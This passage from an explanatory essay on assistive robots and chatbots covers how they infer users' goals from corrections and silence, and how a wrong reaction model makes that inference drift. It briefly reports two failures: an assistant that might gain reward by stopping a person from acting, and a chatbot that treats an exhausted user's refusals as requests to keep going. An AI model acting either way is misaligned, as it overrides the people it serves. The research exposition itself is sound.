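In this formula, ξ_r is the robot's planned path, ξ_h is the path the person intended, and U_h is her push, which is zero except at the moment she pushes. The matrix A determines how the change spreads along the path, and μ determines how far a given push bends it. The robot assumes only that she would prefer the bent path to the original.

It then looks for weights that make the intended path score as far above the planned one as possible, with a penalty for moving away from the weights it started with. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the solution is very simple:

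new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Φ gives each feature's total along a path. If a feature's total is higher on the intended path than on the planned one, its weight goes up in proportion to the difference. The step size α reflects how unsure the robot was of its initial weights, so a robot that started out confident changes its weights less with each push.

Suppose the robot tracks two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the mug, with weights of 0 and 0.5. With these weights, it avoids spills but doesn't account for height. Its planned path, which is high and level, scores 0.2 for closeness and 1.0 for uprightness. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally twists the wrist a little. The corrected path scores 0.6 and 0.8. The differences are +0.4 and −0.2, so with α set to 1, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.3.

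She wanted the weight on closeness to rise, and it did. But the weight on uprightness fell as well, although she had no complaint about it. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. It can spoil the next plan, as the scores of three possible paths show (all of these numbers are invented):

| Path | Closeness | Uprightness | Score before the push | Score after changing both weights | Score after changing closeness only |
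|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and level | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.50** | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Low and nearly level | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.51 | **0.69** |
| Lowest, with the mug tilted | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | **0.54** | 0.66 |

With both weights changed, the robot brings the mug down as low as it can and tilts it on the way. If it had changed only the weight on closeness, it would have picked the path she was asking for.

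Losey and colleagues tested a remedy called *one-at-a-time* learning. The robot assumes that each push is meant to correct a single feature, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example that feature is closeness, so the weights become 0.4 and 0.5. If she also wants to correct the angle, she can do so with her next push. The rule needs features on comparable scales, since otherwise the feature that changed most might just be the one with the largest numbers.

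Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the mug lower but tended to pull it towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot during 5.24 moments on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. Most of the difference came from pushes that undid earlier accidents. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules gave the same result.

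A robot that learns weights can need fewer corrections than one that simply adopts the bent path. In another simulation, a person wanted the arm to keep coffee away from a laptop. When the robot only bent its path, it changed the path a little near each push, and she needed more corrections and more effort to get the arm where she wanted. When the robot learned weights, it replanned the whole route, and after four corrections it avoided the laptop by itself. A weight also applies in places where nobody has pushed yet, such as above a second table.

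### Trials with a real arm

Losey and colleagues then ran two studies with people and a seven-jointed arm. In one, ten people with technical backgrounds each worked with a robot that learned and with one that gave way and then returned to its plan. The three tasks were getting the arm to hold a cup upright, to carry it closer to the table, and to keep it away from a laptop. Participants attempted each task twice with each robot. Because the researchers couldn't know what participants privately wanted, they chose the goal themselves and demonstrated the correct motion beforehand.

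With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, they gave it 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the robot that couldn't learn. They didn't find it more predictable (4.7 compared with 4.9), and one participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". The improvements were large, but a robot that can't learn is a weak baseline, and the learning robot had only one weight to learn in each task.

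The other study tested both learning rules with twelve people. In one task, the arm's only error was carrying the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended closer to the correct values. When only the height weight was wrong, one-at-a-time learning protected the angle weight, which was already correct, but learned the height weight significantly worse than updating everything did. One possible reason is that when a push meant to correct the height changed the angle more, the robot ignored the push's effect on height.

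In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt they had less to undo, but their pushes were no lighter or shorter. Losey and colleagues suspect that the rule is most useful when there are several things to teach. That seems plausible, but two tasks with two adjustable weights can't establish it, and a real household would involve many more features, including some the designer never thought of.

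### When two explanations always move together

One-at-a-time learning handles accidental changes, but it is much less useful when a correction unavoidably changes several things at once. Someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from a cup beside it, lengthens the arm's path and changes its posture, and the size of each change doesn't show which one she intended.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose having the user correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the user moves the objects around it, until the motion is acceptable. Since the robot's path hasn't changed, only the object the user moved can explain the edit. The robot and objects are virtual, shown in extended reality, so the user can also swap a full cup for an empty one or put the arm somewhere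 dangerous without breaking anything.

The most telling test places a cup next to a laptop when only the laptop matters. Given corrections to the robot's path, all four learning models learned to avoid the area around both objects, not just the laptop. Given edits that moved the laptop away, only the model with hand-built descriptions of where each object was relative to the robot's gripper learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two models that had to work out such relations themselves learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method without enough information about the scene failed.

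Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections and edits themselves, and have not yet studied whether other people would edit a scene this way. The failure of the path corrections is still informative, because the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to teach.

### Corrections that only make sense together

The kitchen assistant multiplies the odds by one factor per evening, which is correct only if her reactions are independent given her goal. Losey and colleagues make the same assumption about pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly this assumption can fail.

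In their task, two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person wants it on the other side, without the arms squeezing or stretching it. But she can push only one arm at a time, so pushing one towards the right place distorts the bag, and she then pushes the other to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push by itself concludes that she doesn't care what happens to the groceries.

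Li and colleagues instead calculate how likely the whole sequence is under each candidate goal:

1. After each correction, the robot scores the resulting path under that goal. It adds up these scores, with a setting that makes earlier corrections count for less, and subtracts the effort she has spent pushing.
2. It compares the total with the best total she could have achieved with the same number of corrections if this were her goal.
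3. The closer she came to that best total, the more likely the sequence, again by an exponential rule. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of the goal.

The robot therefore lowers the probability of a goal if her pushes would have been a clumsy or unnecessary way to pursue it. Briefly distorting the bag no longer suggests that she is careless about the groceries, because nobody could do better with one pair of hands. Searching for the best possible sequence is slow, but the robot can do it before the task starts and store the results.

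Nine people each corrected the robot's two arms in five episodes, and the robot had to identify the right goal from three candidates. It succeeded 82.2% of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections as a whole, but only 31.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it treated each correction as independent. The independent method sometimes ranked the right goal highest at first, then ranked it lower as more corrections came in. A third method, which used only the final path after the person had finished, succeeded 53.3% of the time, partly because people could never get both the position and the shape of the bag right along the entire path.

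Interpreting a sequence of corrections as a whole doesn't always improve accuracy much. In an online task with 15 participants, using only the final path worked about as well when people had one robot to correct. With two robots, it was 31% accurate, compared with 82% for interpreting the whole sequence. The study was small and accuracy varied a lot, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The result is a reason to check whether one reaction caused the next before multiplying their probabilities together.

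### Updating a belief about 10^400 houses

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to three candidate goals, and Losey and colleagues handled a continuous range of weights by keeping only the best guess. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has too many possible houses for either approach to be practical, so their assistant's neural network learns to update its estimate of the goal.

During training, a simulated player builds houses whose blueprints the researchers know. The network receives the history of what both players have done so far and learns to make four predictions:

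- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the player will do next
- how much reward is still to come
- which action the assistant should consider first

Before each move in training, the assistant runs a *tree search*, as programs that play chess and Go do. It simulates an action, samples a response from its prediction of the player, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it thinks possible. It continues from the resulting position, repeats the process many times, and favours the actions that led to the best results. If the network gives a 70% chance that a block is surplus, removing it has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The kitchen assistant makes the same calculation when it is 70% sure about the table.

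This is how one broken block can lead the assistant to take down the rest of a row, as in the wall example, without anyone having written a rule about wall height. Once the broken block is part of the history, the network's predictions also change for the neighbouring positions, presumably because the houses it trained on tended to have level walls. Removing the other blocks then has a positive expected reward. The assistant needs its memory for this. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, the assistant's contribution to the house dropped from about 25% to nothing.

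They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which has to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time. The PPO assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong and lowered its reward, and the player's own successes and mistakes made the reward too noisy to learn from. The best of many variants built about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero with the same simulated player. That variant earned reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting.

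### Choosing a simulated person

AssistanceZero gets its reaction model from the simulated player, not from a formula for how likely each reaction is under each goal. If that player behaves unlike a person, the assistant learns to misinterpret people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of simulating a person.

Two of the models are trained only to maximize reward. One uses PPO with a setting that makes it approximately noisily rational, and the other uses AlphaZero, the program that AssistanceZero extends. Three more imitate recordings of real players. Five people built only 18 houses for these recordings, half alone and half with an experienced human helper. One model learned from the solo recordings, one from the assisted recordings and one from both. The last three are hybrids that use tree search to find reward, starting from what an imitation model would do.

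The comparison below covers the two reward-seeking models and the versions of the other two models that were trained on all the recordings. A model's prediction error is lower when it gave a higher probability to what real people did while building alone.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
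| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Hybrid | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-seeking models build much faster than people and predict their actions badly. Imitation predicts individual actions best, but its small errors accumulate over a long task, so it falls behind. The hybrid predicts almost as well as imitation and works at close to a human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight players, then tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the hybrids did best overall, and those trained with the reward-seeking players did worst.

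These results count against the exponential rule, at least in long tasks. The rule may work better for a push on a robot arm, which has an immediate effect and few sensible alternatives, than for building a house, which takes hundreds of actions that can be done in any order. The results don't show that value is irrelevant to what people do, since the hybrids also search for reward, but they suggest that a designer should start with recordings of real people and use value to fill in what a small number of recordings leaves out.

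For their main results, Laidlaw and colleagues used the hybrid simulated player that had learned from all the recordings. Alone, it needed 245 building actions to complete about 90% of a house. With the assistant, which built about 26% of the house, the player needed 179 actions and completed slightly more. An assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper saved the player only about four actions.

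Sixteen people then each built a house five times, once for practice and once under each condition in varying order, without knowing which helper they had. In line with the simulations, they rated this assistant well above the imitator for helpfulness. They were particularly impressed when it removed several wrong blocks after they themselves had broken one or two. This is a surprisingly good result for a reaction model that began with recordings of five people.

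### Reactions in words

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language assistant in this way. Messages would replace building actions, and a written task description would replace the blueprint. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Researchers have since built several of these parts.

REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the candidate goals are sentences in ordinary language. It assumes a fixed model of how a user with each goal would respond, and plans using that model. The tests use a different simulator for the user, which matters because an assistant tested on its own reaction model will look better than it is.

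A written goal adds a difficulty that the bag of groceries didn't, because the helper isn't given a list of candidates. In the construction task of *MindZero* (2026), a helper must propose plausible goals from scratch and revise them at every step while a person puts together two blocks of particular colours. Help is useless if it comes too late, but helping towards the wrong goal and changing course later can be even worse.

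The reaction model can also be a language model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simulated user that privately assesses the assistant's last answer before writing each message. The assessment includes a line of reasoning, a rating and a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instructions ("Yes", "No" or "Partially"). The aim is to match both what real people write and how they judge the answer. Separating the two is sensible because a user may think an answer is poor but reply only with another question.

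*Learning through Discernment* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. A small language model classifies the user's reaction as either a clear verdict on the result or unclear. Sarcasm, hedging, silence, thanks for the effort, and moving on without comment all count as unclear. Only a clear verdict gets a score: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 if one part missed what the user asked for, and 0 for wrong.

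In the kitchen example, this rule would leave the assistant at 60% after any number of silent evenings. That would prevent drift but also discard evidence that is right more often than wrong. A score also gives the assistant less information than a revised goal would. A score of 20 means the assistant missed something, but it has to go back to the user's words to find out what.

An assistant can also help without inferring a goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that supplies only text that is easy to predict, such as boilerplate code, and stops where the next words become uncertain. The person makes the decisions that depend on what she wants. This assistant needs no reaction model and can't infer the wrong goal, but it also can't take over a task whose details depend on her preferences. A kitchen assistant built on the same principle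 might wipe the table around the papers without moving them.

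## When the loop corrects a wrong inference and when it strengthens it

After one evening in the kitchen, 240 of the 400 people who wanted their papers left on the table have said nothing, and their assistants are now more confident that these people want a clear table. Later evenings may correct the mistake, since each one gives the person another chance to object, or they may make it worse. A short calculation shows which to expect.

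### Which way the belief moves

The calculation is easiest with *log-odds*. The odds in favour of "cleared" are its probability divided by the probability of "left", so at 60% they are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a factor for each reaction, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [P(reaction | cleared) / P(reaction | left)]

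The added term is the reaction's *log-likelihood ratio*. Log-odds of zero correspond to a 50% belief, and positive values favour "cleared".

Suppose that she wants her papers left and that the assistant clears the table every evening. How far its belief moves on an average evening depends on how often she really gives each reaction, written q:

average change = Σ q(reaction) × ln [P(reaction | cleared) / P(reaction | left)]

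The symbol Σ means a sum over the possible reactions. The loop tends to correct the mistake if the result is negative and to strengthen it if the result is positive. The rates q come from her, but the probabilities inside the logarithm come from the assistant's reaction model, so the same behaviour can correct the mistake in one assistant and strengthen it in another.

If the assistant's reaction model is right, an objection changes the log-odds of the wrongly inferred goal by ln(0.05/0.40), or −2.08, and a silence changes them by ln(0.95/0.60), or +0.46. The user objects on 40% of evenings, so the average change per evening is 0.4 × (−2.08) + 0.6 × 0.46 = −0.56, and the loop tends to correct the wrong inference.

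Another assistant expects her to object 90% of the time if she wants her papers left alone. An objection adds −2.89, and silence adds +2.25 because this assistant thinks she would very likely have objected if she minded. The average change is 0.4 × (−2.89) + 0.6 × 2.25 = +0.19, so the assistant becomes more confident of the wrong goal even though she behaves exactly as before.

There is a 22% chance that she says nothing on the first three evenings. If that happens, the assistant that assumes she objects to unwanted clearing 40% of the time becomes 86% confident that she wants the papers cleared, and the one that assumes 90% becomes 99.9% confident. If she objects on the fourth evening, their confidence falls to 43% and 99%. The first assistant leaves the papers alone from then on, while the second would need two more objections in a row before it stopped clearing them.

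These averages hold only while the assistant keeps clearing. Under the rule from the first evening, it stops as soon as its belief falls below 50%. This protects many people from the bad reaction model, because a single objection on either of the first two evenings is enough to make the assistant stop. After ten evenings, about 3% of the assistants that assume 40% are still clearing, compared with 25% of those that assume 90%. Eventually all the assistants that assume 40% stop, but roughly one in nine of those that assume 90% never do.

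Stopping can also cause *lock-in*, where the assistant no longer does anything that could show it to be wrong. Someone who wants her table cleared still objects now and then. If she objects on the first evening, the assistant leaves the papers where they are from then on and never gets another reaction to learn from.

### What a wrong model settles on

Another way to write the average change explains why the belief goes where it does. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), measures how badly a set of predicted probabilities p matches the true rates q. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. With a little algebra, the average change becomes:

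average change = D(q‖predictions under "left") − D(q‖predictions under "cleared")

If she wants her papers left and the reaction model is right, the predictions under "left" match her behaviour exactly. The first divergence is then zero, so the average change can't be positive. An accurate reaction model therefore corrects a wrong guess on average, however confident the assistant was at first.

Neither hypothesis matches her behavior for the assistant that assumes 90%. It expects objections on 90% of evenings under "left" and 5% under "cleared", but she objects on 40%. The divergence from her actual behavior is 0.75 for "left" and 0.56 for "cleared", so the assistant comes to favor "cleared" as the closer fit.

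Statisticians have known the general version for sixty years. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner with a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe how, when observations are independent, belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In the kitchen, the assistant therefore settles on the goal whose predicted reactions come closest to hers, which may not be her goal. The result also applies when the assistant's list of possible goals omits her real one.

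Berk gave an example in which the belief never settles, and the same could happen in the kitchen. If she objected on just under 44% of evenings, both goals would fit her reactions equally well for the assistant that assumes she objects to unwanted clearing 90% of the time. Its belief would swing between near-certainty that she wants the table cleared and near-certainty that she doesn't, for as long as it kept clearing. Reactions in a real kitchen also depend on each other, since a tiring week can keep her from objecting for several evenings in a row. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which beliefs still converge when the data are dependent and no hypothesis is correct.

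The assistant's confidence can't be used to detect a wrong inference, because its belief approaches 100% whether it has found the person's goal or only the least bad of the goals it considered.

### How wrong the reaction model can be

Nobody can measure a person's objection rate exactly, so it matters how much error the loop tolerates. The table varies the rate the assistant assumes for someone who wants her papers left where they are, and keeps the rate at 5% for someone who wants them cleared away.

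| Assumed objection rate | Average change if she really objects 40% of the time | True rate below which the assistant drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.45 | 11% |
| 40% | −0.56 | 18% |
| 60% | −0.47 | 26% |
| 90% | +0.19 | 44% |

Here the assistant starts to drift only when it assumes a rate of about 86%, more than twice the true one. Guessing too low slows it only a little in this case and protects people who rarely speak up. The slowdown is larger for people who do want a clear table. Their assistant's log-odds rise by 0.33 an evening with an assumed rate of 40%, but by only 0.09 with 20%.

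Learning more slowly doesn't stop the loop from strengthening a wrong inference. If an assistant halves the weight of every reaction, the reactions still strengthen the inference on average, but half as much.

An assistant can also underestimate how often people make stray objections. With β at 3, the noisily rational model gives a rate of only about 0.02%. If someone who wants the table cleared actually objects on 5% of evenings, her reactions would shift the assistant's inference in the wrong direction, by about −0.11 an evening on average.

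In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied the same question for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot picks the single reward that best explains what a person did, given an assumed model of how people act. The researchers can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward the robot infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. They can do this for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model.

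This sounds fatal, but the construction is peculiar. It changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data and leaves nearly identical actions unlikely. Real people aren't like that. For smoother behaviour, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising reward makes someone prefer one option, a further rise must not make her switch back. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

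Their experiments were consistent with the bound. Some used simulated people in small grid worlds who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or who cared too much about nearby rewards. Another used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then changed the assumed model of the player step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. The estimate of where the players were trying to land got steadily better, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

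One imitation built from ten players' pooled data is weak evidence about real people, and it is based on demonstrations rather than reactions. In these experiments, the unknown reward is also a number on a continuous scale, so a slightly wrong model produces a slightly wrong estimate. The kitchen assistant instead chooses between two goals. A moderate error in its model slows it down, but an error past the threshold eventually makes it certain of the wrong goal.

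The assistant could learn her objection rate instead of assuming it, but this is difficult because someone who wants her papers left but rarely objects produces much the same record as someone who is happy to have them cleared. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour and found it difficult without some prior knowledge of those biases. In the kitchen, the assistant could get that knowledge by asking her on a few evenings what she had wanted and comparing her answers with how she had reacted. Until then, it should assume that she objects less often than a designer would hope.

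### The assistant's own actions

A correct model of the user's reactions doesn't help if the assistant also treats something that isn't a reaction as evidence of what she wants. The easiest such mistake is to count its own behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, found that earlier work on cooperation mistakenly treated an assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Their assistant helps a person reach a goal, for example by fetching keys and opening doors in a grid world. It assumes that she has a joint plan in mind, with a part for each of them. Under this assumption, an outside observer could reasonably use both of their actions to infer the goal, because both would follow from her plan. But the assistant chose its own actions without knowing the goal, so they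 can't reveal it. If it treats them as evidence anyway, it can infer from its own inaction that she wants something that needs no help, which gives it a reason to remain inactive.

In the kitchen, suppose the assistant reasons that a helper who knew her wishes would be twice as likely to clear the table if she wanted it cleared than if she didn't. Each time it clears the table, it adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds that she wants it cleared. Its reaction model is right and she objects 40% of the time, so her reactions still contribute −0.56 on average. The total is +0.14, so the loop now strengthens the mistake. The same happens if the assistant replaces "twice" with any factor above about 1.7.

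Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, the assistant conditions on do(action), which means it treats the action as set from outside and infers nothing about what caused it. Only her actions and words then change the weight of each goal. The assistant still has to remember what it did, because its actions explain the state of the world. For example, if it cleared the table itself, finding the table clear in the morning is not evidence about her goals.

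### One reaction counted twice

The next error occurs when an assistant stores both its current belief and the reactions, then uses one to update the other. It can avoid this by storing only the belief, or by storing only the reactions and recomputing the belief from them each time.

If the kitchen assistant logs her reactions and rereads the whole log every evening as though it were new, then after three silent evenings it has counted the first silence three times, the second twice and the third once. It puts the probability of "cleared" at 96%, when it should be 86%. On the fourth evening she objects. The assistant counts the objection once and all three silences again, so it puts the probability at 92% instead of 43%.

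Counting every reaction twice would make the assistant overconfident without changing which way its estimate moves on average. Rereading a log does more harm because the earliest reactions count the most, so a few quiet evenings at the start can outweigh much more protest later. The bias gets worse if the assistant writes down its conclusions. A note that reads "prefers a clear table" looks like something she said, although it may only record that she went to bed early one evening.

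This could happen in chatbots that have long conversations or store memories. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, proposes that every answer a chatbot gives contains guesses about the user, which stay in the conversation and affect how the chatbot interprets the next message. Its answers would then depend more on its own earlier reasoning and less on what the user has just written, while the user may feel increasingly understood.

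Yao illustrates this with a user who has to write a report by morning explaining a serious mistake they made at work. At midnight, the exhausted user keeps refusing to write it. The chatbot knows from earlier conversations how much the job matters, so it takes each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish the report. Eventually it points out that the user is still there, talking to it.

The drift criterion explains the error in this scene. If the chatbot's model gives a tired person who wants to finish the same probability of refusing as a person who wants to stop, a refusal has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, and further refusals can't change the chatbot's inference. Staying in the conversation isn't evidence either, because people keep arguing with a chatbot for many reasons.

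This is a plausible description of how things can go wrong, but the evidence for it is weak. Yao relies on direct observation of long conversations and acknowledges that the framework has no mathematical model and hasn't been tested in a controlled experiment. Yao cites a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even an ideally rational user can come to believe something false when talking to a flattering chatbot. But that result is about the user's beliefs, and provides little evidence about whether the chatbot's picture of the user gets worse.

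Yao also claims that drift can slow but never reverse during a conversation unless someone clears the context. This is wrong as a general law, because drift does reverse when an assistant has a good reaction model and clean bookkeeping, by 0.56 an evening in the kitchen example. The claim could still be true of particular chatbots, and an experiment could test it.

Yao proposes ending the conversation, comparing several systems, and having the system refuse some requests. A more targeted remedy is to store the user's words and actions separately from the assistant's conclusions, and to recompute the conclusions from those words and actions alone. Each reaction then counts once, however often the assistant reviews it.

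### When she tires of objecting

Yao also describes people correcting a familiar chatbot less often because a small correction no longer seems worth interrupting a smooth exchange. The same could easily happen in a kitchen, where someone who has objected four times this month may feel that a fifth objection isn't worth the effort. Bıyık's model of interventions would then predict more silence.

The table above shows that if her objection rate falls below 18%, even the assistant that correctly assumed 40% when she bought it begins to drift, because its reaction model is now out of date. At 10%, its log-odds rise by 0.21 an evening, slightly faster than those of the assistant that expected 90% from the start.

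A designer could add fatigue to the model by assuming that a tired person who wants her papers left alone objects 10% of the time. This stops the drift, but it hardly helps the assistant learn what she wants, because someone who wants the table cleared objects 5% of the time, and the two are very hard to tell apart by their reactions. On average, the assistant would need about a hundred evenings to gather as much evidence as one objection provided under the original model.

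The better remedy is for the assistant to stop depending on objections. It can check whether the papers are back on the table in the morning, let her object with a single word, or ask her. It should also give less weight to her silence the longer she has lived with it. When she does object, it should act on the objection, because being ignored would give her good reason to stop objecting.

### When her goal changes

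Everything so far assumes that she wants the same thing every evening. In the robotics thesis *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Benjamin Newman (2024) argues that home robots have to keep adapting to a person instead of learning her preferences once, partly because working with the robot can change them. A related thesis proposal on the CMU Robotics Institute website lists more ordinary reasons someone might set a table differently: who is coming to dinner, what she is physically able to do that day, or a whim.

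Ordinary Bayesian updating handles a change of goal badly, because it gives an old reaction as much weight as a recent one. Suppose that for thirty evenings she wants the table cleared, then she starts on her taxes and wants her papers left there. By then the log-odds that she wants it cleared have risen to about 10.4 on average. They now fall by 0.56 an evening, so the assistant keeps clearing away her tax papers for nearly three weeks. Its inference is correct under its own model, but its overwhelming evidence is about what she wanted before she started on her taxes.

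The usual remedy is to build the possibility of change into the belief. Before it considers each evening's reaction, the assistant allows for a small chance h that her goal has switched since yesterday:

belief before the reaction = (1 − h) × old belief + h × (1 − old belief)

With h at 2%, or one change every fifty evenings, its belief in "cleared" never rises above about 97%, however many silent evenings go by. One objection then lowers it to 69%, and another the next evening lowers it to 21%. But two stray objections in a row can also overturn a correct belief. A designer has to choose h based on how often the person changes her mind, which few designers will know in advance.

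Newman's thesis has a more elaborate version for tidying tasks such as organising a cupboard. A large model learns from many users and supplies a starting guess, and a small linear model then adjusts that guess using the individual's corrections. Small models suit this job because they can change quickly.

An assistant that adapts quickly may make the opposite mistake and treat an exception as a change. If she leaves wedding invitations on the table for one night, it shouldn't conclude that the house rules have changed.

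### A thermostat that learned from exceptions

People have lived with this problem since the first learning thermostats. The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, drew up a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made to its settings and kept revising it. A motion sensor also turned the system down when nobody seemed to be home. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, and members of ten households kept diaries for three weeks. (This is Mark Newman, not the author of the robotics thesis.)

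One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of taking it off the wall. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat treated the change as a daily preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant had the opposite complaint. He called his thermostat arrogant because when he set a temperature for the evening, it would change it back. A single learning speed couldn't have satisfied both men. The thermostat needed a way to tell which changes were meant to last.

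Yang and Newman name nine participants who thought the Nest remembered their settings well enough and eight who thought it learned badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours. Most participants liked the thermostat overall, chiefly because it was pleasant to use and they could control it from a phone.

However, once people had settled into a schedule, they paid less attention to the thermostat, as the fatigue argument predicts. A thermostat that treated the resulting lack of feedback as approval would have inferred too much from it.

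Yang and Newman's main remedy is *exception flagging*, in which the thermostat learns from ordinary use but people can mark a change as one to forget. In the kitchen, she could say "just for tonight" and the assistant would leave its belief unchanged. She would have to do this only when something unusual happens. But Yang and Newman point out that people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional, and that it isn't clear when best to ask them later.

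The study has clear limits. Eighteen of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men, most participants were affluent and technically skilled, and the researchers didn't know how the Nest's algorithm worked. They had people's accounts of what it learned and screenshots of some schedules, but no measure of how often it was wrong. Nest later published a revised scheduling method that, in the company's own simulations, saved an additional 6.1% on cooling energy and 5.6% on heating energy over its previous one. However, a schedule can save energy without being the one people wanted.

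### When she adapts to the mistake

Some people in the Nest study found ways to get around the thermostat. One man decided that it memorised whatever he did, so he erased the schedule and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Another had found his home at around 80 °F because the sensor had registered him as away. He turned the feature off but didn't trust that, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours. A third kept correcting the thermostat when it wrongly registered him as away. Later it stopped detecting when he really was out, and he suspected his corrections were the cause, though he eventually blamed its position on the wall.

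These people were reacting to what the thermostat had done as well as to the temperature. A learning algorithm might infer from their behaviour that they preferred three changes a day, or that the hall was unusually busy that afternoon. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* describes a field trial in Washington state between 2013 and 2015 in which people also changed their temperature settings after they got a Nest, some up and some down. The meter data can't show why, but a model of their reactions based on how they used their old thermostats would have been out of date as soon as the new one was installed.

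In the kitchen, she might learn to take her papers upstairs at six, before the assistant gets to them. If the assistant knows that she clears the table herself every evening and no longer objects, it will probably take this as strong evidence that she likes the table clear. But she is moving her papers because of the assistant's mistake, which she has stopped trying to correct.

The economics paper *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends Berk's result to learners in this position, whose own actions produce the data they learn from. The hypothesis that comes closest to the data then depends on the learner's actions, which in turn depend on the hypothesis it believes. If its behaviour settles down, the learner is acting sensibly on a belief that fits the resulting data better than the alternatives it can consider.

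In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. The performances vary by chance around a fixed average, and nothing the instructor says has any effect. But she doesn't know about regression to the mean, and believes that each performance equals the last one plus the effect of praise or criticism. If she praises the above-average performances and criticises the rest, a praised student does worse next time by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and a criticised one does better by the same amount. So she concludes that criticism works, and starts to criticise performances that were slightly above average. She now praises only the best performances, which are followed by even bigger falls, so praise looks even worse to her than before.

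Esponda and Pouzo stress that such beliefs can stay wrong even if the learner keeps trying every option, because the fault lies in the set of explanations she considers. The kitchen assistant therefore can't correct its inference just by clearing the table on some evenings and not on others. Its reaction model also has to include the possibility that the person is working around the assistant.

In practice, the assistant should condition its expectations on what it has recently done. Carrying papers upstairs means one thing in a house where nobody touches them and something else in a house where a robot has cleared them away every night for a month. A sudden change in her habits soon after a change in its own deserves suspicion. (An assistant that chose its actions to bring about such changes would be steering her, which calls for different safeguards.)

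It would also help if she could see what the assistant believes. Yang and Newman noticed that people rarely wanted to study how the Nest worked, but would adapt even with a partial understanding of it. They suggest explaining the device in small pieces while people are using it for something else. As it reaches for the papers, a kitchen assistant could mention that it thinks she likes the table clear. She can then correct that belief directly, which takes less effort than moving her paperwork upstairs every evening.

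## Noticing that none of the considered goals fits

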